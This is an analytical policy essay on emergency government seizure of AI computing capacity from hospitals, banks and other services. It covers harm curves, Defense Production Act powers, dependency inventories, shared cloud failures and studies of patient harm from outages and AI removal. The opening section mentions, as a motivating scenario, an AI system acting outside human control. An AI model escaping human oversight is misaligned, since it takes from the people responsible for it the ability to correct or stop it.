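# Taking AI computing capacity from hospitals, banks and other critical services in an emergency: the harm, the order of removal and the limit

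## What would be taken, from whom, and under what power

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialized chips and the servers, networks, cooling and electricity that keep them working. Private companies own most of this computing capacity. A government might want to redirect part of it to defense in a severe emergency, such as an AI system acting outside human control or a large attack that people carry out with AI's help. No government has yet done this. Hospitals, banks, logistics firms and public agencies now run some of their daily work on the same chips, so a government that took capacity would also be deciding whose work stops.

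Defenders would want the capacity because a finished AI model can run in as many copies as there are chips to hold them. Each copy can search software for flaws, write and test repairs, read network logs for traces of an intruder, or watch what other AI systems are doing. When an attack spreads in hours or days, there is no time to build a data center, so defenders would have to use existing capacity, most of which is already in use. OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter because it sells AI services, argues that defending the United States against AI-enabled cyberattack requires both the strongest defensive models and secure computing to run them on. Writers of AI scenarios have gone further and imagined a president using emergency powers to pool rival AI companies' computing in a single project. That would take capacity from both the companies' own research and their customers, and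 these are very different losses.

### The chips and the work they do

Accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. General-purpose server processors handle most other computing, including a hospital's patient records, a bank's ledger and a port's booking system. If an order took only accelerators, a hospital could still read its patient records but would lose the program that summarizes them. If the order took a whole data center, or its electricity, the hospital would lose both. Most large outages and cyberattacks have hit general-purpose systems, so estimates of harm based on them would probably be too high for a hospital that lost only accelerators. They could be too low where staff have handed a task to a model and no longer practice it themselves.

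A *workload* is any computing job or service that occupies capacity. *Eviction* is the removal of a workload so that another can run in its place. The harm it causes depends a good deal on the kind of workload.

Training builds or improves a model. A large training run uses thousands of connected accelerators for weeks, and its operators save its state at intervals because some chips will fail anyway. After an eviction, they restart from the last saved state. Suppose a company runs 10,000 accelerators and saves every half hour. Eviction without warning would destroy 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,500 accelerator-hours. With enough warning to save once more, the company would lose almost no work. The delay may still matter greatly to the company, but it may have very little effect on anyone's safety that week. Stopping a training run also frees a single, tightly networked block of chips,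 which a defender would need to train their own model.

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. In batch inference, nobody is waiting for each answer. For example, an insurer may submit a million claims in the evening and collect the results by morning. Eviction does no harm until the deadline passes, but then the harm may come all at once. In live inference, a person or machine is waiting for each answer, such as a doctor with a patient in the room or a payment system that must approve or refuse a card in a fraction of a second. Eviction can then cause harm within seconds.

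Still, many live workloads are dispensable. Planners worry about those that belong to a *critical service*, meaning a service whose interruption soon endangers life, payments, the supply of essentials or the work of government. Many critical services use AI without depending on it. *Dependence* is the degree to which the service fails or worsens when its AI workload stops. It varies largely with the *fallback*, meaning the staff, paper, older program or other provider that takes over when the AI is gone. A clinic whose doctors use a model to draft letters can go back to typing them, but a hospital that no longer employs anyone to read scans at night cannot go back to having staff read them. A critical service may also have a *hidden dependency*, an unrecorded need for something labeled non-critical. For example, an ambulance dispatcher's mapping software might call a model that its provider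 has filed under consumer applications.

An operator can sometimes free capacity without evicting a service, by moving it to a smaller model, shortening its answers or lengthening its queue. The service gets worse but keeps running, which engineers call *graceful degradation*. If that still frees too little, someone has to perform *triage*, as in an emergency room, and decide which workloads keep their capacity.

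### How much exists, and how much to take

*Nominal compute* is the total capacity of the accelerators owned by legitimate actors, including companies, universities and agencies. *Mobilizable compute* is the part that a government can in practice redirect to defense. It is smaller because some chips are in other countries, have too little memory for the defenders' models, or have connections too slow for them to work together. Others are in buildings not secure enough for a secret model, are broken, or are still waiting for power. Mobilizable compute grows with time, since engineers can hand over more in a week than in an hour. A planner who sets a target as a percentage of nominal compute may therefore be asking for a far larger percentage of what is available.

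The cost of taking capacity is an *opportunity cost*, the value of what the capacity would otherwise have done. Rental prices are a poor measure of it, because a hospital and a maker of novelty pictures may pay the same hourly rate for the same chip, even though losing it in an emergency would do more harm at the hospital. A government would direct its order to the company that operates the chips, but much of the harm would fall on that company's customers and then on the customers' patients, depositors and clients, none of whom the government has dealt with.

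Suppose all the same that someone has estimated the harm of each possible removal. Sort the removals from least harmful to most, carry them out in that order, and plot total harm against the share of capacity taken. The result is the *harm curve*. Write *x* for the share taken, *H*(*x*) for the total harm and *B*(*x*) for the total defensive benefit, both in the same unit. The decision rule is to keep taking capacity until the harm of the next unit equals its defensive benefit:

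*H*′(*x*\*) = *B*′(*x*\*)

where the prime marks the change that one more small unit brings. If the very first unit already does more harm than good, the right amount is zero. If the next unit still does more good than harm when the mobilizable compute runs out, the right amount is all of it.

An invented example illustrates why the rule is applied to the next unit of capacity and not to the totals. Suppose that taking a share *x* of the capacity does total harm *H*(*x*) = 50*x*² and brings total benefit *B*(*x*) = 40*x* − 30*x*², so that each further unit does more harm than the last and helps the defenders less. The harm of the next unit is 100*x* and its benefit is 40 − 60*x*, and the two are equal at *x* = 0.25. A government that takes a quarter of the capacity does about 3.1 points of harm for 8.1 points of benefit, a net gain of 5. If it takes half, it has a stronger defense but no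 net gain, because harm and benefit are both 12.5 points.

Political limits may stop the process earlier. If the public, the companies or the courts will accept only a share *p*, the government ends up taking the smallest of *x*\*, *p* and the mobilizable share. In the invented example, a ceiling of 15% still yields a net gain of 4.2, or 84% of the best possible result. The last units before the optimum add little, at least where the curves are this smooth, so stopping somewhat short of it gives up only a small part of the gain.

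The harm curve gets steadily steeper only if each removal does its harm independently of the others. This assumption fails when two services are each other's fallback, because losing both is much worse than the two separate losses added together. The benefit can also have a threshold, since half the chips needed to train a defensive model in time may bring no benefit. In such cases a planner has to compare benefit minus harm, *B* − *H*, at several values of *x*, the amount of capacity taken, because the point where the two slopes are equal may be only a local maximum. Benefit and harm also change with duration. A fallback that holds for a day may fail within a week, so the planner has to redo the calculation as the emergency goes on.

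### The Defense Production Act

In the United States, the obvious legal instrument is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The relevant part still in force is Title I, which gives the president two powers over what companies do with their property.

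Under the priority power, the president can require a company to accept a government order and perform it ahead of all its other contracts. The Department of Commerce's regulations provide two ratings: DO orders go ahead of unrated work, and DX orders go ahead of both. Agencies routinely place such orders. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the Defense Department's use of Title I of the Defense Production Act alone at more than 300,000 times a year. To obtain computing capacity this way, the government would order accelerator time from a cloud company, pay for it, and leave the company to make room.

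A priority order sets which customers come first but largely leaves the supplier to choose which customers without rated orders lose capacity. That choice may not limit harm, because a cloud company might drop the customers with the weakest contracts, or those whose chips are easiest to clear, even if others could better spare the capacity. The government could reduce this risk by placing rated orders on behalf of hospitals too, but it would have to know beforehand which hospitals needed them.

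The allocation power reaches further. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to the extent that national defense requires. The regulations give it three forms. A set-aside would make a cloud company reserve, say, a tenth of its accelerators for future rated orders. A directive would make the company take or stop a particular action, such as by suspending a training run. An allotment would cap how much capacity may go to a given use, such as video generation. Officials would need tools like these to take capacity in the right order along a harm curve. Baker regards allocation as an extraordinary tool, better suited to an emergency such as a war or a rival nation's decisive breakthrough in AI.

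The Act very probably covers computing, since its text includes services and facilities, and Baker names priority access to cloud computing, generally or in times of crisis, as a possible use. It is less clear how a limit that Congress placed on Title I would apply. Before the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the market so badly as to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the wording that Baker quotes requires them only for control of the civilian market. That wording also refers to a "material", not a "service", and an hour of rented accelerator time looks more like a service.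 Most of the important cases on the Act date from the 1950s, so nobody can be confident how a court would read it, and a careful president would make the findings anyway.

The Act's past use is only a partial guide to how it would work for computing. When the government used priority orders in 2020 to steer raw materials to vaccine makers, the displaced buyers waited longer for goods, but a hospital removed by its cloud company would immediately lose services it was already using. The hospital might also have no claim for damages, because the Act shields companies from liability for actions taken to comply with an order. A priority order for a company's model, rather than its chips, also raises the question of whose terms of use apply, which was central to the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

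The president rarely signs such orders. A 2012 executive order divided the powers among departments by type of resource. Computing fits none of the specialized categories, such as food, energy or health resources, so it falls to Commerce. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the priority system, and the department has passed much of the authority on to other agencies, including Defense. The division is easy to change. A local news report, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), describes an amendment that lets Interior and Energy use certain energy powers independently, after an earlier revision the same year. Energy powers matter here because whoever can direct electricity toward or away from a data center also has some control over its computing capacity.

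Title I is also temporary. Under the law in force in early December 2026, it expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. A stopgap funding law moved the expiration to that date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so the short extension hardly reflects hostility to the Act. Still, Congress has let the authority lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that a few provisions never expire, including the liability shield and the section on voluntary agreements with industry. During a lapse, the government could therefore still ask companies for capacity under the Act, but it could not use Title I to compel them.

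A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, but would let the president use the priority power only in a national emergency that he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, though as of August the Congressional Research Service knew of no companion bill in the Senate. The new condition would probably be easy to meet in an AI emergency, because the president could declare a national emergency himself.

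In 2021, Australia's parliament added "government assistance" powers to its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which covers data storage and processing among other sectors. When a serious incident affects critical infrastructure and no other regulatory system offers an effective response, the home affairs minister can authorize directions that require a company to act or refrain from acting. For a cyberattack, the minister can, as a last resort, authorize the country's signals intelligence agency to intervene directly. Unlike the American power, which begins with a purchase, the Australian powers depend on an incident, and any direction must be a proportionate response to it. It is unclear whether a direction could require an unaffected data center to hand its chips to defenders elsewhere.

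Under either power, a government could reach the operator of the chips more easily than it could find out who depends on them. Section 705 of the American Act would help somewhat, since it lets the government survey an industry and, if necessary, subpoena its records. Officials could use it before an emergency to ask cloud companies what runs where. But Baker found in 2021 that the bureau in charge had last published an assessment of the country's AI industry in 1994.

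## Finding out which critical services depend on the capacity

A company ordered to give up computing capacity can see which chips each account is using, but often can't tell from its contracts and bills whether the account belongs to a games studio or to a firm whose software alerts stroke doctors. A hospital that uses the software knows what its doctors need, but may never have heard of the company that runs the chips. Before officials can draw any part of a harm curve, they have to combine what the companies and hospitals know into an inventory of which services depend on which capacity. The inventory should start from the services, because there are far fewer critical services than cloud customers.

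### The inventory

1. List the critical services and break each into functions. "Hospital care" is too broad to be useful, while "getting a stroke patient to a specialist" is about right.
2. Trace every AI tool in the function to the company that runs the model, then to the cloud it runs on, and then to the data center and type of chip. Several suppliers may stand between the hospital and the chip, and the tracing has to go through all of them.
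3. Record the fallback, how long it would hold, and whether it needs computing capacity of its own.
4. Record how long the function can wait before harm begins.

A hypothetical entry might describe a program that checks brain scans for clots and pages the specialist on call, work that can be delayed only by minutes. The hospital buys the program from an imaging company, which rents GPUs in a cloud company's data center two states away. The fallback is for a radiologist to read the scans without the program. This works indefinitely during the day, when a radiologist reads each scan within minutes. At night, one radiologist covers four hospitals and can keep up only until a few patients arrive together.

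A planner needs separate figures for how long a service can wait and how long its fallback can last. A bank may be unable to wait even a second for a fraud score, yet be able to run for days on an older program that catches less fraud. A city that uses a model for flood planning might be able to wait a month but have no fallback after that.

The hospital can say what the tool does, what staff would use instead and how long the work can wait, and the cloud company can say which building and chip the tool runs on. Errors are most likely in the links between the two, because a software supplier may have changed its model provider last month without telling anyone. Such links also exist within a single company, and Uber has audited its own services for them. Staff who answer a questionnaire about fallbacks tend to describe the written plan, so planners would probably learn more by switching the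 tool off for one quiet shift. Officials would have to keep the finished inventory secret, because an attacker could use it as a list of targets, and they would need a copy they could read with the network down.

### Use and dependence

The same tool can be a convenience in one organization and a necessity in another, depending on the fallback, as these invented cases show.

| Sector | The tool | Use without dependence | Dependence |
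|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Flags suspected strokes on scans | A radiologist reads every scan promptly anyway | At night, nobody looks at a scan until the software pages them |
| Banks | Scores card payments for fraud | An older set of rules takes over | The bank has retired the rules and declines any payment without a score |
| Logistics | Assigns trucks to loading docks | Dispatchers check the plan and could make one by phone | The warehouse no longer employs dispatchers |
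| Government | Reads benefit applications | Clerks decide every case, and the model only sorts them | The agency has too few clerks to pay claims on time |

Published adoption figures show how many organisations use AI, but not how many depend on it. The best ones cover banks. iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a speech by Pedro Machado of the European Central Bank (ECB), puts the share of large supervised banks that deploy AI at more than 85%. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first includes older statistical models for credit risk and fraud. Both count a bank whose legal team is trying out a chatbot the same as a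 bank that uses a model to check every payment.

The US health department's technology office reported in 2025 that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI includes risk scores for sepsis or readmission, some of which are formulas that an ordinary processor can compute quickly. A hospital could therefore be among the 71% and lose nothing if a government took every accelerator in the country. Another hospital might have no predictive AI in its records system but send all its night scans to an outside company that needs accelerators to operate.

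The US Government Accountability Office, in *Generative AI Use and Challenges at Federal Agencies* (2025), counted 1,110 AI use cases at 11 federal agencies in 2024, almost double the 571 in 2023. A use case can be anything from a trial with a few staff to a system that handles every claim. AI use in logistics is even harder to identify, because freight and warehouse companies mostly appear inside general business surveys. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, but that average covers hotels and builders as well as hauliers. A planner can use these figures for little more than deciding where to send questionnaires first.

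Dependence can also differ between parts of one public service. Public climate services turn weather and climate data into advice on floods, heat, farming and energy. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, distinguish the upstream bodies that produce the data from the downstream services that tailor it for a town or a company. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an upstream body, runs its own supercomputers and has dedicated GPUs in Bologna. The downstream services rent commercial AI models, and the leading private firms among them run on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. If a government took capacity from those clouds, the Centre could probably still issue forecasts, but a town might lose the tool that uses them to help decide which streets to clear. An inventory that listed "weather forecasting"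 as one service with its own computers would omit the downstream services' dependence on commercial clouds.

### What regulators already record

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the act, so supervisors have reason to look beyond the firms themselves.

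The rules for the register, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), come close to the inventory described above. For each function, the bank enters whether it is critical, the target time in hours for restoring it, and whether stopping it would have a low, medium or high impact. For each supplier behind a critical function, the bank enters how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether an exit plan exists and whether the bank has identified an alternative. The bank also numbers the suppliers by their place in the chain, with the company it pays at 1, that company's subcontractor at 2, and so on.

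An official would have trouble using the register in an emergency. The restoration target is how quickly the bank hopes to restore a function, which may differ from how long its customers can wait. Banks enter any target below one hour as 1, so a target of 50 minutes looks the same as one of half a second. They enter 0 when they have set no target, so sorting the column from smallest to largest would put those functions first. Each firm also writes its own definitions of low, medium and high, so a "high" from one bank may be a "medium" from another. Banks don't have to name the alternative supplier, which makes it hard to check whether the alternative runs on the same cloud.

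AI is hard to find in the register. Firms choose from 19 types of service, including software licensing, data analysis and three kinds of cloud service, but there is no type for AI or accelerators. A bank might buy fraud screening from a software company that uses an AI developer's model on a large cloud. The bank would list the software company at rank 1, the developer at rank 2 and the cloud at rank 3. All three would be listed under the same type, probably "software as a service", because the rules require this for every supplier in a chain. An official who recognized the developer's name could guess that a model was involved. If the software company ran its own model on rented GPUs, its entry would look the same as that of a company renting ordinary servers.

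The register leaves out some suppliers. For functions that are not critical, firms can generally omit their outside suppliers' subcontractors. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has also confirmed in a published answer that firms leave out a direct supplier's technology subcontractors if the supplier does not itself provide a technology service. If a bank hires a debt collection agency that uses an AI system to handle calls, for example, neither the system nor its cloud would appear. An exception applies if the bank judges that the subcontractor's technology in effect serves a critical function directly. But the bank has to notice this first, so the register could easily miss such dependencies. Supervisors could partly fix this without a new law by asking firms to record whether a service uses AI and on what type of chip, because the rules already let firms add information of their own.

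The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee themselves. They assessed each supplier's importance and how easily firms could replace it, then gave the suppliers a chance to respond (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). In November 2025 they named 19 critical providers. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, the data center operator Equinix and the data company Bloomberg, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

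Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Business Quarter also notes that a bank can depend on a model developer even when its contract is with another software supplier. An ECB contributor to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) lists subcontracting as an issue for future attention. The ECB has also collected information on banks' AI strategies and use cases, according to a June 2026 letter from ECB Banking Supervision (2026). Officials could match those use cases against the registers to produce something closer to an AI inventory than any other sector has.

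Britain's version is newer and covers fewer companies. Under its critical third parties regime, the Treasury names suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) gives July 13, 2026 as the start of oversight for the first four, which are units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In January a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to name the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July list met only the cloud part of that request. Adding a company during an emergency would be too slow, since HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) allows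 around six months for each decision.

British regulators can require information from the four companies and make rules for them, which would help with an inventory. But the oversight covers only what the companies supply to finance, according to the notes to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. A regulator could learn that a bank's fraud screening runs in a certain data center without learning that an ambulance service's software runs there too.

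The United States has no single register of which critical services depend on which AI computing capacity. Banks must notify their federal regulators when they hire outside companies for certain bookkeeping and data-processing work, and the regulators may examine those companies. Under health privacy rules, hospitals are expected to consider which of their applications matter most as part of contingency planning, but they keep the results themselves. A 2025 White House memorandum directs most federal agencies to publish their AI uses every year, chiefly so that the public can see the risks. Nobody has combined these records with the cloud companies' information about which chips serve which account. The Commerce Department could fill the gap by using the survey power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if it acted in time.

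### Accelerators and ordinary servers

One could object that most of this work is unnecessary. Patient records, payment ledgers and port booking systems run on ordinary servers, so an order covering only accelerators would spare them. The losses would fall mainly on chatbots, image generators and office assistants. On this view, officials need a short list of exceptions and can skip the inventory.

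Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said in autumn 2026 that most current uses of AI in finance involve limited autonomy, according to The Brussels Times. A person who uses a model only for advice can usually keep making decisions without it, though more slowly. Bank ledgers built before large AI models also had to work without them, and many banks have probably not changed the core of theirs since.

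A system can keep running while the work that passes through it stops. Companies are now building AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, into the processes around records and ledgers. Suppose an agent reads insurance claims, checks them against the policy, enters the decision and triggers the payment. If the agent lost its accelerators, the ledger would keep running and still balance, but no new claims would reach it. An engineer who checked whether the ledger was up would report no problem. Lagarde said that agents are also beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies and finding weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on.

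Less obviously, a critical service may depend on AI capacity for maintenance. According to iason's summary, banks are extending AI from credit and fraud models to IT operations, among other functions. If a bank relies on agents to diagnose faults and install repairs on its ordinary servers, losing accelerators would do little on the first day, but the servers would become less reliable as faults piled up. The bank might need those agents even more during a cyberattack. Taking their capacity for national defense would then weaken the bank's own defense, so the official would have to compare what each use protects.

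The objection is probably right about most core systems for the first hours or days of an emergency, but it weakens as the emergency goes on and as organizations replace the staff who could do the work without AI. The evidence on both sides comes mainly from banks, which supervisors watch closely, and there is little reason to assume that a warehouse or a benefits office has kept as many of its older arrangements. Switching off the AI would settle the matter for any one service, provided the test checked whether work still gets done and not just whether the main computer stays on.

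### Shared failure

An inventory that lists each service separately can still mislead, because services can fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. The argument is conceptual, but financial regulators have reached a similar worry from experience. Morrison Foerster cites a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms. The four companies that Britain named are also the parents of four of the 19 that the EU named, so a bank that moved its work from London to Frankfurt might well stay with the same supplier.

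Two rival AI products can run on the same cloud. A hospital that buys its main product from one company and its backup from a competitor may believe it has two independent systems. Suppose each product is down 1% of the time for reasons of its own. If the failures are independent, the hospital is without both 0.01% of the time, or a little under an hour a year. Now suppose both run on a cloud that is down 0.2% of the time. The hospital is then without both about 0.21% of the time, or 18 hours a year, nearly all of it because of the cloud. A government order could be worse than any such outage because it would target the cloud deliberately. If it took every accelerator there, both products would stop at once.

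This is a *common cause*, where one event stops two services that do not depend on each other. In a *cascade*, one service fails and brings down another that relies on it. Amazon's account of its October 2025 cloud outage describes a cascade inside the company, in which an error in the network addresses of a database service disrupted the service that starts new virtual servers. Another cascade occurred in Texas in 2021, when power cuts reached gas facilities that supplied power stations.

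A common cause appears in the inventory as the same cloud, data center or model in two rows. To find a cascade, the planner has to check whether the service in one row is a supplier in another, and follow the links from there. Officials can often stop a cascade by protecting its first link, and they may have hours to do so if the next service has a fallback. They don't have that time with a common cause, so they have to deal with it when they write the order.

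One way is to take a third of the accelerators from each of three clouds of equal size instead of all the accelerators from one. Each cloud could then keep its most important customers running, and a hospital's main product and its backup might both keep working. However, the defenders would get scattered chips, which are acceptable for running many separate copies of a finished model but much less so for training a new one.

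A backup provider also needs enough capacity for all the services that plan to switch to it. Twenty hospitals may each name the same provider as their backup, and each plan may be sound by itself. But after an order, all twenty would switch on the same afternoon, to a provider that had just lost a third of its own chips. Before counting any of those plans as a fallback, the planner has to add up the capacity all twenty would need and compare it with what the provider would have left.

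## What happens to patients when hospitals lose their systems or their AI

Nobody has measured what would happen to patients if a government took AI capacity from hospitals. Researchers have measured a larger loss, when criminals shut down the computers of whole hospitals, and a smaller one, when doctors at a few clinics worked without one particular AI tool. A planner has to estimate a point between these two for the hospital part of the harm curve.

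### Ransomware and deaths in hospital

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization out of its own computers until it pays. In a hospital, it can cut off access to patient records, scans and drug-dispensing machines all at once. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) matched attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Hospital volume fell by 17 to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients who were in the hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38%.

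The mortality figure was calculated using a method called difference-in-differences. Patients in hospital on any given day are sicker than the average admission, because people with short stays have already gone home. They would therefore die more often than recently discharged patients even without an attack. To correct for this, the researchers measured the same gap in death rates at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it.

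Neprash and colleagues compared the attacked hospitals with two control groups. The first was similar hospitals in the same state but a different regional market, so that patients diverted from an attacked hospital would not distort the comparison. The second was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, which presumably shared whatever weaknesses attract ransomware. Their appendix reports a rise of 1.27 percentage points on a base of 3.74% compared with the first group, and of 1.40 points on a base of 3.64% compared with the second.

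Estimates based on two quite different control groups were nearly the same, which is a good reason to believe that the attacks did harm. The size of the harm is less certain. The standard error of the first estimate implies a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or a relative rise of 11% to 57%. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier working paper by the same team (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), used a broader version of the first control group and found a rise of only 0.77 points, or 21%, which was not significant at the 5% level.

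The working paper also found no significant rise in deaths within 30 days, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the one in hospital deaths. The attacks may mostly have hastened deaths that would have come within the month anyway, in which case few years of life would have been lost. A planner can reasonably treat the deaths as real while being unsure how much life each patient lost.

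The harm also depended on how severe the attack was. McGlave and colleagues found that deaths in hospital rose by 36 to 55% in the 31 of the 74 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. Among outpatient services, imaging lost the most revenue, 44% in the first week. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper on radiology, describes how one hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network kept its imaging going in 2020. Radiologists looked at images on the scanner's own screen, saved them to discs, wrote reports on paper, and used the phone and fax. This worked only because the hospital still employed people who could read a scan unaided.

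Nearby hospitals took most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat, including nearly all the displaced emergency visits. After one attack on four facilities, emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by 15%, according to *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024). Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already at the neighboring hospitals. Rural patients had a harder time because the nearest unaffected hospital was farther away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) puts the distance and travel time at four to seven times the urban figure.

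A government order could remove the same AI tools from every hospital in a region on the same day. Neighboring hospitals would then receive extra patients while missing the same tools. During the ransomware attacks, neighboring hospitals were working normally, so multiplying the deaths from those attacks by the number of hospitals under an order could understate the harm, at least if the order disrupted each hospital as much as ransomware would.

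### A failure at hundreds of hospitals

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The researchers were already scanning the hospitals' internet addresses for a project to detect ransomware. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, and about 8% took more than two days.

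This outage resembled a government order more closely than ransomware does, because one event hit many hospitals and nobody had broken into any of them. A government would probably keep the chips for longer than six hours, though. The researchers were observing from outside, so they could tell that a service had stopped responding but not whether a nurse had found a way around it or a patient had suffered. Their sample also included only hospitals that use Epic's records software. The study therefore gives planners an idea of how widely and how long a shared failure can disrupt hospitals, but it doesn't estimate deaths.

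The researchers also classified the 1,098 interrupted services by purpose. Only 239 dealt directly with patients, such as fetal monitoring or access to scans. Another 169 supported the hospital's operations, including staff schedules and bill payment, and most of the rest were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. If an official exempted everything a hospital runs, the exemption would also cover services unrelated to care, such as donation pages.

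### Losing only the AI

The most direct evidence on how doctors perform without an AI tool they are used to comes from colonoscopy, where software analyzes the video from the scope and marks possible growths. Clinics judge doctors largely by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and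 that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The two groups of patients also differed, but the later group had more men, who have more adenomas than women, so that difference alone should have raised the rate slightly.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, gave a more reassuring result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it was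 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after removal than at the start.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured doctors at different stages. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and their last phase ran for months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish figure would describe the first days after a hospital loses its AI, and the Norwegian figure the months that follow. However, the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. Its interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, almost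 as large as the Polish one, and several of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase.

Neither study describes a likely result of a government order. Colonoscopy software usually runs on a unit in the procedure room, so an order aimed at data centers would not reach it, and a missed adenoma causes harm years later. Doctors' skills might also weaken in other specialties while a tool is in routine use, but that is a guess. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found direct evidence of this weakening only in the Polish study and classed it as an early signal. Some hospitals have already begun to adopt safeguards for their doctors' skills, according to Diaz (2026) in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*.

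### Why removal can cost more than the AI gained

It is tempting to assume that a hospital without its AI goes back to where it was before it bought it. Let *q*₀ be the quality of its work before the AI, *q*₁ the quality with it and *q*₂ the quality after removal. The benefit of the AI was *q*₁ − *q*₀, but the harm of removing it is

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) + (*q*₀ − *q*₂).

The last term is whatever the hospital lost while it had the AI. If the hospital lost nothing, the harm equals the benefit.

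Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized colonoscopy trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 points. If doctors' unaided rate had meanwhile fallen by the 6 points that the Polish study suggests, removing the AI would lower the detection rate by 14 points. This figure is only illustrative, because it combines results from different countries and different doctors.

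Staffing probably accounts for more of the last term than skill does. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised cancer detection and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. Suppose a screening program had responded by letting 44% of its readers go. After an eviction it would have 56 readers for every 100 it needed, and it could not replace the other 44 within days. Two people normally read each scan in Sweden, so the program could cope for a while by dropping the second reading, which would reduce the number of readers it needed to about 50. An emergency department with only one radiologist at night would not have that option.

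The operator should tell a hospital before clearing the chips that run its AI, because a hospital could do worse with an alert screen that stays on but shows no alerts than with one that is switched off. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, apparently because they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

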